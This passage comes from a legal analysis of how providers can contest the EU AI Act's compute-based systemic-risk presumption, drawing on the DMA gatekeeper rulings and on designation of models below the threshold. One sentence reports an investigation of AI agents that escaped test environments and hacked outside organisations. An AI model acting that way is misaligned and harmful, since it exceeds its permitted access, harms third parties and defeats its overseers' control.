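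The Commission has written much more detailed rules for other proceedings under the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. It receives the documents mentioned in them, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions if they agree not to pass the contents on. These rules do not cover decisions on contested classifications, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a minimum time to reply in those cases.

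Access to the file could matter a great deal in a dispute about rank. The Commission may compare the company's model with rival models still in training, using forecasts that their developers sent in confidence. The company is entitled to see its file, subject to the protection of other firms' business secrets, so it could lose because of a comparison it cannot check. The arrangement for outside lawyers and experts would largely solve this, and the Commission could presumably offer something like it case by case.

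The Commission can also check the company's claims. Its powers to evaluate models let it demand access even to a model's parameters and source code, and it can send formal requests for information. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that a provider can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading reply, as well as for breaking the rules themselves. A company that exaggerated its model's weaknesses would be taking a serious risk if the Commission followed up.

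### What acceptance and rejection do

Filing arguments does not suspend any duties, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines give the Commission a deadline to respond. Contesting the presumption is therefore of little use to a company that wants to avoid the duties for the next few weeks.

At the speed in the Commission's hardware example, with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak, the company would pass 10^25 FLOP around 24 December, ten weeks after its notification. If the Commission accepted the company's arguments before then, the model would never enter the class. The Commission would still expect the company to begin assessing risks when training started on 1 December.

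If the Commission accepted them on 1 March 2027 instead, the company would be free of the extra duties only from the day it was notified. Acceptance is not retroactive, so the company would have owed those duties since 24 December, even if its forecast had been right. A failure to report a serious incident in January would presumably remain a breach.

A provider that notifies early has weaker evidence because its model is unfinished, but it may get an answer before the duties apply. A provider that waited for results from the finished model would miss the two-week deadline.

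Rejection confirms that the model belongs in the class. Its provider owes the duties from the moment the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), not from the date of the decision. For the company in the example, the duties again start on 24 December.

The Commission can also turn an acceptance into a rejection after a new notification. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it learns that such a change is coming, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

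Developers keep improving models after release, and the improved versions still count as the same model. Suppose the European Commission accepts the company's forecast that its model will score 46 to 61 points, and the company then finds a better way to fine-tune the model and reaches 75. The company would have to go back to the Commission, even if it had used hardly any more compute. The Commission says its decisions may consider uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a later reassessment. For example, it could accept the forecast on the condition that it will reassess the model if the finished version scores above 61.

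Even if the Commission accepts a company's arguments, it can later designate the same model under the broader criteria it applies to models below the threshold. For example, a company may show that its model is behind the leaders, but the Commission could still return it to the class because of its number of business users.

### Why the comparison moves

The Commission judges whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models" at the time of notification. The compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, so as the most advanced models use more compute, it gets easier for the provider of a model just above the threshold to rebut the presumption.

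The compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fourfold a year, so a run that matched the largest in the spring of 2024 would use only about a thirtieth of the compute of the largest run two and a half years later. The company's model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have less than a fifth of the compute of any of the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

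The European Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold and how well compute indicates that the model is among the leaders. A provider whose model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an easier case than one whose model used 2 × 10^26. But being close to the threshold is not enough to rebut the presumption, so the provider also needs its model's test results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at roughly 10^25 FLOP, outscored models from OpenAI and Google on reasoning benchmarks. A developer with twice that compute and equally good methods could hardly claim that its model was far behind theirs.

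Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best model in late 2026 scores 80 on the company's tests and the weakest model the Commission counts among the most advanced scores 72. The company's highest forecast for its own model, which already includes the full allowance for fine-tuning and tools, is 61, or 11 points below the weakest of those models. A tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, so to reach 72 the model would have to beat that forecast by as much as an eightfold increase in compute would add. The evidence therefore appears to manifestly call the presumption into question.

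The result depends heavily on how far below the leading models the Commission sets the cutoff. If it included models that score 58, the top of the company's range would be above the cutoff, and the company might well lose. The guidelines do not specify how many models can be "amongst" the most advanced, or whether a model has to trail the leaders overall or in every important skill. A model that is far behind on most tests but level with the leaders at finding security flaws could therefore be classified either way.

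Suppose another company had notified the regulator of a model with the same forecast two years earlier, when the leaders scored 50. The forecast range of 46 to 61 would have included that score, so the company's contest would probably have failed. The two models would be equally capable, and equally useful to someone who wanted to misuse them, but only the earlier one would be in the class.

Such a gap could be large. Even if training methods improve only threefold a year, the slowest of the published estimates, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP using 2023 methods, which is far above the threshold the EU chose soon afterwards. The model could still leave the class because other models had improved even faster.

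Comparing a model with the frontier suits a law about the most advanced models, but a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, is no smaller when a competitor releases a better model. The Act relies on the Commission to designate models that pose such dangers, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

Comparing models with a moving frontier helps new models more than old ones. A provider whose model was at the frontier when it notified the Commission has no express right to ask for reassessment once the frontier has advanced, although the provider of a designated model can ask after six months. The Commission could fill this gap through the conditions it may write into a decision, but a provider that never contested its classification has no such decision.

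Providers of models released before August 2025 are in a better position because they have until August 2027 to comply. If Meta waited until then to notify the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B, the Commission would presumably compare it with the most advanced models of 2027, about three years after its release. Meta would have a very strong case against the presumption, even though training the model took almost four times the threshold amount of compute.

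If the threshold stays where it is, more providers of models above it will have arguments like these, and the Commission will have to consider each one individually with a limited staff. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would remove many of the easy cases at once.

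### The record up to December 2026

Very little is public about how the procedure has worked. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to trade secrets, but no official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Neither the Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement nor its explanation of its new powers, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, gives figures for notifications or contests. It is therefore unclear whether any provider has filed arguments under Article 52(2) or whether the Commission has accepted any.

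More is known about enforcement in general. During the first year, providers had to comply but the Commission could not penalise them. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an AI Office official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It still prefers what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It may use its formal powers if those talks do not resolve its concerns, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), but how it will use them is difficult to predict. A provider and the AI Office could therefore settle a doubt about classification in these talks,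 without a decision that others could learn from.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reported that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which had not yet been in informal contact with the office. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office must already have had a working idea of which models were in that class. It has not explained how much of this idea came from notifications and how much from its own estimates.

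The first big dispute has been about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Nobody appears to be arguing that the companies' models are too weak to be in the class.

Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing record. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab could not even tell whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol were separate models or two versions of the same one. The answer may depend on training details that only OpenAI and the Commission know. A published list would help only in part, because it would omit both models that had left the class after a successful contest and models whose providers had wrongly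 failed to notify.

As a result, a company considering contesting the presumption cannot find out how far behind the leaders it needs to be, whether the Commission trusts forecasts, or how long a decision takes. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the Commission applies the test consistently.

Even with complete figures, a small number of contests would not prove that the threshold covered the right models, because many providers have little reason to object. The leading companies cannot plausibly claim that their models are behind, and most of the relevant providers have already signed the Commission's code of practice, which commits them to much of the same work. The companies best placed to contest are those like the one in the example, with a large training run and a middling model. But to win, such a company has to tell the regulator in writing that its new model is not among the best,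 probably just as it is preparing to sell it.

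## How strong a rebuttal must be: the EU gatekeeper cases

No provider is publicly known to have contested the AI Act's presumption, but companies have been contesting a very similar one in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) since July 2023. The DMA, a 2022 EU law, puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain numerical thresholds, and the clause that lets the company argue otherwise closely resembles Article 52 of the AI Act. EU courts have ruled several times on how convincing such arguments must be.

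### Two rebuttal clauses

A company is a gatekeeper under Article 3(1) of the DMA if it meets three requirements, none of which is a number. Article 3(2) presumes each of them from figures, which the General Court's *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024) sets out:

- The company has a significant impact on the EU market if its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
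- Its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers if it had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year.
- Its position is entrenched and durable if the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that reaches these figures must notify the European Commission, and Article 3(5) lets it include counterarguments. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide. If the arguments are strong enough, the Commission may open a market investigation and gather evidence from rivals and customers. It decides service by service, so Microsoft can be a gatekeeper for Windows without being one for its browser.

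| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company files | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments", with its notification | The same |
| What it has to show | That "exceptionally", because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it does not meet the requirements | That "exceptionally", because of its specific characteristics, the model poses no systemic risk |
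| When the Commission rejects | It may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption | It must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated if the provider has also failed to demonstrate the absence of risk |
| Investigation stage | Yes, with a target of five months | None |
| Deadline for the first decision | 45 working days | None |
| Duties during the contest | None until six months after designation | Apply once the model meets the condition |

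The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act bring the two procedures closer together by borrowing the word "manifestly" from the DMA and the phrase "the burden of adducing evidence" from its recital 23. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, quoted that recital and then described the company as bearing the burden of proof, so the phrase probably means more than a burden of production.

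### TikTok's rebuttal

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the user threshold. ByteDance's EU turnover had been below €7.5 billion in each of the previous three years, but its worldwide market value was above €75 billion, and meeting either financial threshold is enough.

ByteDance argued that its value came mainly from its business in China and so was a poor measure of its importance in Europe. It also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because many of its users also used rival platforms (multi-homing), where businesses could reach them. The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July and received a reply a week later. On 5 September it rejected the arguments without an investigation and designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper for TikTok.

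ByteDance challenged its designation in the General Court, which refused to suspend it while the case was pending and ruled on the merits in July 2024. Under Recital 23 of the DMA, the Commission should consider only elements that "directly relate" to the thresholds. The General Court held that this does not limit companies to numerical evidence. For the third presumption, the only rebuttal evidence the recital mentions is how many years the service has exceeded the user thresholds, which is the fact that creates the presumption. If no other evidence counted, no company could rebut it. The recital does exclude arguments about market definition and about efficiencies from a company's conduct.

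The more important question was how strong the evidence had to be. ByteDance argued that a company should get an investigation if it raised doubts or offered prima facie evidence (enough to support a claim if unanswered). The General Court disagreed, holding that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard and that a company's arguments must be capable of showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question (paragraphs 70 and 71 of the judgment). But it also said the Commission could not demand evidence that rebuts a presumption "once and for all".

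The test is easier to meet than it first sounds, because a company has to make it highly plausible only that the presumption is unreliable in its case, not that it isn't a gatekeeper. Suppose a company shows that most of its 50 million users opened its app by accident. The user figure is then a bad guide to the app's importance, but the app may still be important to the people who use it on purpose. The company would have called the presumption into question, and an investigation could settle whether it is a gatekeeper.

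On the Chinese business, the General Court found that the Commission had wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant on the ground that the company met the other threshold. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the court held that a company may use low turnover, along with other evidence, to show that its presence in the EU is limited and that its market value does not reflect what it could soon earn from users there.

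The court agreed with the Commission that the Chinese origin of ByteDance's value was irrelevant in itself, because a company can use value generated in China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance would have had to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, and it had produced no such evidence.

The General Court also rejected the multi-homing argument. It considered using several social networks common, and found the overlap with Facebook and Instagram unsurprising because many TikTok users already had accounts there when TikTok launched in the EU in 2018 and could be expected to keep using them. The Commission had found that users spent significantly more time on TikTok than on other social networks.

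### The appeal and the Advocate General's opinion

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) reports that the court's Grand Chamber, a large panel for important cases, heard the appeal on 12 May 2026, and that it was the first gatekeeper appeal to get that far.

At the hearing, ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests and that the General Court had merged them. On this view, a company must show that its case is exceptional to escape designation, but to get an investigation it need only present arguments that are supported by evidence and bear on the presumption. The Commission replied that there is one test and that the company bears the burden throughout, including during an investigation. The judges asked whether the two tests would lead to different results in the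 end. The Wolters Kluwer commentary doubts that they would, but concedes that a company can hardly foresee how much evidence it will need.

The two sides also disagreed about Article 3(5), under which the Commission "may" open an investigation when a company's arguments are good enough. The Commission thought "may" gave it a choice, while ByteDance thought the Commission had to open an investigation once that condition was met. Three weeks later, in a case about other services, the General Court's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) adopted the Commission's reading.

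In his opinion of 15 October 2026, Andrea Biondi, the Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice on the case, proposes dismissing the appeal (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). He keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he restates as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate". He sides with ByteDance on "may", so the Commission would have to investigate before rejecting arguments that pass the test. He also holds that a company must send all its rebuttal material with its notification and cannot add to it later.

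An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and Biondi addressed only the parts of the appeal that the Court had asked him to. The Court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026. If it follows him, the test will be no easier to pass, but any company that passes it will be guaranteed an investigation.

Schrepel, a competition law scholar, objects that the DMA on this reading reverses ordinary EU competition law. Under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which bans abuse of a dominant position, the authority has to prove its case. The courts treat a very large market share as evidence of dominance, but the company can rebut it under the ordinary rules of evidence and can bring new evidence in court. Under the DMA, the company carries the burden of proof, has to meet a higher standard and must produce all its evidence at the start. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments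 for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance judgment. He attributes these differences to the DMA's design and does not blame Biondi for them.

The Commission answers that ordinary competition law was too slow. The General Court noted the legislature's finding that competition law applies only after the event and requires long, case-by-case investigations of complex facts. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing, ByteDance accused the Commission of targeting fast-growing challengers along with entrenched companies. The Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was exactly why the law should apply, since it is meant to stop platforms from becoming untouchable.

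Schrepel is right about the contrast, but he compares two different kinds of decision. A finding under Article 102 means that a company has broken the law and may have to pay a large fine, and the accuser normally has to prove that. Designation involves no accusation and only determines which rules a company must follow from then on. Schrepel's objection is stronger on late evidence, because refusing it saves little time. The Commission had nine weeks for the TikTok decision and could have considered a few more documents.

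### Which rebuttals have succeeded

The Commission's decisions show how it applies the test. The times in the table run from the company's notification to the Commission's decision on the rebuttal.

| Service | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's browser, Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook | Accepted at once | About nine weeks |
| Apple's iMessage | Accepted after an investigation | About seven months |
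| Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Accepted after an investigation | About seven months |
| X (social network) | Accepted after an investigation | About seven and a half months |
| TikTok | Rejected | About nine weeks |
| Meta's Messenger and Marketplace | Rejected | About nine weeks |

The Commission issued its decision on X in October 2024. It issued the others in September 2023, or in February 2024 where it had opened an investigation. It told the Court of Justice that it skips the investigation when a rebuttal is particularly clear.

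Every company that got an investigation won. Either the Commission opens investigations only when it expects to accept the arguments, or a company that can pass the first test can usually pass the second. The sample of five services from three companies is too small to tell which. Either way, the first nine weeks have mattered far more than the investigation, which explains why ByteDance fought so hard for the right to have one.

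Meta's attempt to exempt Messenger shows how a rebuttal fails. Meta told the Commission that Messenger carried no more than 5 per cent of the messages between businesses and consumers in Europe, but it calculated the figure with a method from competition law and did not explain why that method suited the DMA. It also reported that 73 per cent of users had more than one messaging service, but the survey covered only Germany in 2021. More than a million businesses used Messenger each year, against a threshold of 10,000. The General Court upheld the Commission's rejection in June 2026.

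Meta also complained of unequal treatment because Gmail and Outlook had not been designated despite having millions of users. The General Court replied that the Commission must judge each case separately and is not bound by its decisions about other companies. Meta needed to show that those services' circumstances were comparable to Messenger's, but it had compared only user numbers.

Meta did win on Marketplace, its classified ads service, but not through its rebuttal. On 31 July 2023, four weeks after notifying the Commission, Meta limited the number of listings each user could post. This removed the criterion the Commission had used to count business users, but the Commission still relied on data from the previous three years. The General Court (2026) explained in its announcement of the judgment that this was an error of law, because the Commission must assess the facts as they stand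 when it decides. The Commission had also failed to explain why Marketplace still counted as a service that connects businesses with consumers.

By then the Commission had repealed the designation of Marketplace, in April 2025, after further changes brought the service below 10,000 business users. The court still annulled the designation, because Meta had had to comply with the duties since March 2024 and a repeal, unlike an annulment, does not apply retroactively.

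Meta's two results suggest that a company is more likely to succeed by disputing the facts behind a presumption than by disputing the inference drawn from them. The Commission has to get those facts right and give reasons, and the high standard of proof applies to the company only after it has done so.

### When a rival challenges an accepted rebuttal

A regulator can also be too generous, and the company that benefits will not complain. In *Opera Norway v Commission*, a competing browser maker, Opera, asked the General Court to annul the decision that exempted Microsoft's Edge.

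Opera stood to gain from Edge's designation, because Microsoft would then have had to show Edge users on Windows a list of browsers to choose from, and Opera would probably have been on it. The Commission argued that Opera had no right to sue, partly because it had answered the Commission's questions late and incompletely during the investigation. The court let the case proceed. It found that the exemption affected Opera directly and could do it substantial harm, and that competitors have no right to take part in an investigation unless the Commission asks them (PPC Land, *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case*, 2026).

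On the merits, Opera lost on every point on 2 September 2026. The court accepted the three main reasons behind the exemption:

- Edge was small compared with its rivals. In December 2022 it accounted for 5.8 per cent of web page views in Europe, against 59 per cent for Google's Chrome and 22 per cent for Apple's Safari.
- Microsoft did not fully control Edge, because the browser runs on Blink, an engine that the Chromium project manages. Microsoft can propose changes to Blink, but a Chromium administrator has to approve them.
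- Microsoft's efforts to promote Edge, such as installing it on every Windows computer, had achieved too little. Even on Windows, people spent 20 to 30 per cent of their browsing time in Edge and 50 to 60 per cent in Chrome.

Opera objected that the first reason was a market-share analysis, which recital 23 forbids. The court answered that comparing a service with its rivals is not the same as defining a market. It also held that a high number of users did not have to outweigh everything else. Opera wanted the court to look only at personal computers, where Edge was stronger. But the DMA refers simply to web browsers, and the court saw no reason to divide them by device.

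The judgment also requires the Commission to investigate diligently and impartially, under the EU Charter's right to good administration, even though the company carries the burden of proof. The Commission must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably have obtained, whichever side the material favours. In the Edge case, it questioned competitors, business users, website owners and developers. Fewer than a third of the business users and other participants considered Edge important or crucial.

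The General Court (2026) concluded in its summary that Microsoft had brought sufficiently substantiated arguments "to demonstrate" that Edge was not an important gateway. Microsoft had obtained an investigation by raising serious questions, but the court described the outcome in terms of proof.

The ruling came two and a half years after the Commission's decision and concerned even older data. *EU court ruling preserves status quo*, a statement by the Browser Choice Alliance, a campaign group to which Opera belongs, calls on the Commission to reassess Edge with current figures. A court that reviews a decision on the facts at the time it was made cannot do this, so a rival who thinks the market has changed has to go back to the Commission.

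On 8 July 2026, the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to the designation of its App Store and iOS operating system. According to PPC Land, the court also confirmed that iMessage is a type of messaging service that the DMA covers. That alone does not make Apple a gatekeeper for iMessage, because the service must also be an important gateway, and the Commission had already accepted that it was not.

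### What carries over to the AI Act

The provider would almost certainly bear the burden of proof under the AI Act too. The General Court places it on the company under the DMA, and the word "demonstrate" in Article 52(3) of the AI Act supports the same reading. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the provider would lose, which is consistent with Morgan's view.

The standard of proof is harder to transfer to the AI Act. The General Court derived it from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and the AI Act contains only the first. If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi that "exceptionally" was an unfortunate basis for the test, the high standard will depend mainly on "manifestly". A provider could use this to argue for a lower standard under the AI Act, but it would have to explain why the word "demonstrate" does not require a high one. The DMA also uses that verb, but softens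 it by defining poorly substantiated arguments as those that do not manifestly call the presumption into question, and the AI Act has no such definition.

This matters in practice because the AI rules have no investigation stage. ByteDance pointed out that, in other gatekeeper decisions, the Commission had distinguished between two levels of argument. Arguments that manifestly called a presumption into question led to an investigation, while those that "clearly and comprehensively" disproved the requirements could succeed at once. In its AI guidelines, the Commission uses the "manifestly" wording of the lower level. Read literally, the guidelines would let a provider leave the systemic-risk class with arguments that would only have got a platform company an investigation.

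Suppose the Commission's experts study the forecasts of the company in the earlier example, which plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and estimate a 60 per cent chance that the finished model will be among the most advanced. The presumption is in real doubt, but exempting a model that probably belongs in the class would be perverse. If they put the chance at 3 per cent, the company should win under any standard.

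The difficult case is in between, at 30 per cent, where the company has called the presumption into question and is probably right but has hardly proved its point. The Commission could open an investigation under the DMA, and five months later there would be a trained model to test, but the AI Act requires it to say yes or no.

Casting doubt on the presumption should therefore not be enough for a provider to win. A low standard at the first stage would do little harm under the DMA, because a second stage follows, but the AI Act has only one stage. The provider should have to show at least that its model probably does not belong in the class. Only the EU courts can settle whether it must go further and offer something like Biondi's "genuinely compelling" arguments.

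Until they do, a provider can hold the Commission to its guidelines to some extent. EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them. But they would not let it apply guidelines that contradict the Act, so a provider that relies on the "manifestly" wording risks a court finding that wording too generous. A careful provider would try to prove its case and treat the guidelines as a fallback.

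In the 30 per cent case, the Commission could attach conditions to its decision as a partial substitute for an investigation. It could accept the company's arguments for now and require test results when training ends. The Opera judgment supports this kind of active approach. The duty of diligence in that judgment comes from the Charter, which also applies to decisions under the AI Act, so the Commission could not ignore published benchmark results that favoured a provider just because the provider had failed to send them.

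The Commission's argument about speed is weaker for AI than for platforms. Under the DMA, an investigation postpones the duties by months, so the Commission has a good reason to open few of them. Under the AI Act, the provider has to comply while it waits, so the Commission loses little by examining its arguments closely. But a wrong exemption may do more harm under the AI Act. Wrongly exempting a browser harms competition until the Commission corrects the mistake, whereas if it wrongly exempts a highly capable model, nobody has to assess that model for risks such as help with cyberattacks, and the harm may be irreversible. The Commission therefore has reason to consider providers' arguments fully but require strong proof before granting an exemption.

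The duties continue during a contest, so the lack of a deadline hurts only the provider. The Charter requires EU institutions to act within a reasonable time. Under Article 265 of the EU treaty, a company can formally call on the Commission to decide, and can sue if the Commission has not taken a position within two months. This gets the company an answer, which may be unfavourable.

Biondi's bar on late evidence would be much harsher for AI developers than for platforms. A platform company notifies the Commission about a service that has existed for years, so it already has the user figures it needs, while an AI developer often has no model to test yet. The Commission's guidelines allow for later information, and the Marketplace ruling also helps, because it requires the Commission to assess the facts as they stand on the day of its decision. But that ruling was about what kind of service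 Marketplace was, and a court might not extend it to rebuttal evidence. A developer would be wise to say in its notification which test results it will send and when.

Some lessons about what a rebuttal should contain carry over more easily. Edge avoided designation because Microsoft could compare it directly with Chrome and Safari, whereas Meta relied on figures that covered one country or followed an unexplained method. A provider that wants to show that its model is behind the leaders should likewise name the leaders, run the same tests on its own model and theirs, and explain why those tests are the right ones. Microsoft's argument about Blink would be less useful. A company that builds on another developer's model may have little control over it, but this does not make the model less capable.

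The Commission's refusal to consider safeguards also has a parallel in the DMA, which excludes arguments about the benefits of a company's conduct. Good behaviour does not exempt a company from its duties under either law, though it affects how the company fulfils them.

The gatekeeper cases offer less help with a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at one dangerous skill. Opera's attempt to single out personal computers failed because the DMA treats web browsers as one category. A provider could cite this to argue that only overall capability counts. The Commission could reply that the AI Act addresses risks to public safety, and that a model which leads the field in finding security flaws is dangerous whatever its scores in other subjects. The Act's purpose favours the Commission, although the definition of high-impact capabilities does not settle the question.

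A provider whose arguments the Commission rejects can go to the General Court, as ByteDance and Meta did. The court would check whether the Commission applied the right standard, considered the relevant facts, heard the provider and gave adequate reasons. On technical judgements, such as whether a set of benchmarks fairly measures capability, EU courts usually intervene only if the Commission made an obvious mistake.

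Anyone else would find it much harder to challenge an exemption. Opera could sue because designation would have put its browser in front of Edge's users. The duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, such as testing a model and reporting incidents, give competitors no comparable benefit, so a rival developer could point only to the costs the exempt company avoided. A safety organisation would have even less of a personal stake. Courts will therefore review the Commission's rejections more often than its exemptions, and if the Commission applies too low a standard of proof, there may be nobody who can take it to court.

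Even if a provider can sue, the judgment may come too late. The General Court decided the TikTok case in eight months because it had agreed to expedite it. Meta waited two years and nine months after its designation for a judgment. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow about 45-fold in that time, and few providers will still care how the Commission classified a model that old.

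## Designating models that fall below the threshold

The presumption does not apply to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, however capable it is. Its provider has nothing to rebut and, on the Commission's reading of the AI Act, does not have to report the model. The Commission normally has to designate such a model before the systemic-risk duties apply, and the Commission must justify that decision.

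### How a capable model stays below the threshold

Specialised training data can make a model very good at one subject with relatively little compute. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins instead of text from the web. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ESM3's largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about a tenth of the EU's threshold. Hayes, Rao and colleagues used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known one. Natural fluorescent proteins that differ this much are separated by more than 500 million years of evolution.

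A model can also fall below the threshold through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and similar ways of reusing a trained model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch might then take 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The paper recommends that regulators correct for this saving when they calculate the compute of such models.

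Better algorithms have a similar effect, as DeepSeek's move from V4-Pro to the smaller V4.1-Flash showed. Developers can also enlarge a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. This would reduce a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, so only the larger savings would take it below the threshold.

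Finally, a model can do more computation when somebody uses it, for example by reasoning at greater length or by trying many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that works this way. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a hundredfold saving in training usually requires 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer. That expense would deter a company from offering the service to millions of people, but somebody who wants help with a single cyberattack might pay it. The Act's threshold counts only the computation used in training.

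### Two grounds for designation

Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model if its provider failed to notify the Commission of it, or if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

Under Article 52(1), the ground for designation is a provider's failure to notify. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes such a designation as a response to a provider that broke its duty to report a model with high-impact capabilities. The typical case is therefore a model above the threshold that its provider did not report. Recital 113 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, is a little broader. It also covers a model that meets the requirements for the class but "had either not been known" to do so or had not been reported.

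Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold if it concludes, considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model is equivalent to the leading ones.

| | Failure to notify | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Above 10^25 FLOP and unreported | Below 10^25 FLOP but comparable to the leaders |
| What the Commission relies on | The presumption, or other evidence of high-impact capabilities | An overall assessment under Annex XIII |
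| When the duties begin | When the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |
| Fine for not notifying | Possible | None, if the provider had no duty to notify |
| Express right to ask for reassessment | None | After six months |

The ground for designation can shift the start of a provider's duties by months. Suppose a model gains high-impact capabilities on 1 March 2027 and the Commission designates it on 1 September. If the ground is equivalence, the provider's duties start in September. If the ground is failure to notify, they started six months earlier, and the provider may already have broken several of them.

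Both grounds cover a model that falls below the threshold but matches the leading models on every benchmark. Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) already puts the model in the class, although the Commission's guidelines do not require its provider to notify. The Commission should use the equivalence ground here, because backdating the duties of a provider that had followed the Commission's own guidelines would be unfair.

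Under equivalence, the Commission also bears the burden of proving that the model qualifies, and it must hear the provider before deciding and give reasons. Suppose two models have the same mixed test results, but the first was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the second with 1.1 × 10^25. If nobody can tell whether they rank among the leaders, the second stays in the class because its provider cannot rebut the presumption, and the first stays out because the Commission cannot prove that it qualifies.

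Failure to notify is easier for the Commission to prove, since it can rely on the presumption once it has established how much compute was used. But for that figure it mostly depends on what providers declare. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, a company could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a larger run with little risk of being caught.

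### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission has to take seven criteria into account, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, time or energy that training took;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, including specific types such as "biological sequences", and the state of the art for each kind;
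- (e) benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- (f) its reach among businesses in the EU; and
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The annex assigns no weights to the criteria and sets a figure only for reach. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. Parameters, data and compute all measure size in some way, so a model below the threshold will often look unremarkable on all three. The case for designating it will usually have to rest on what it can do or how many people use it.

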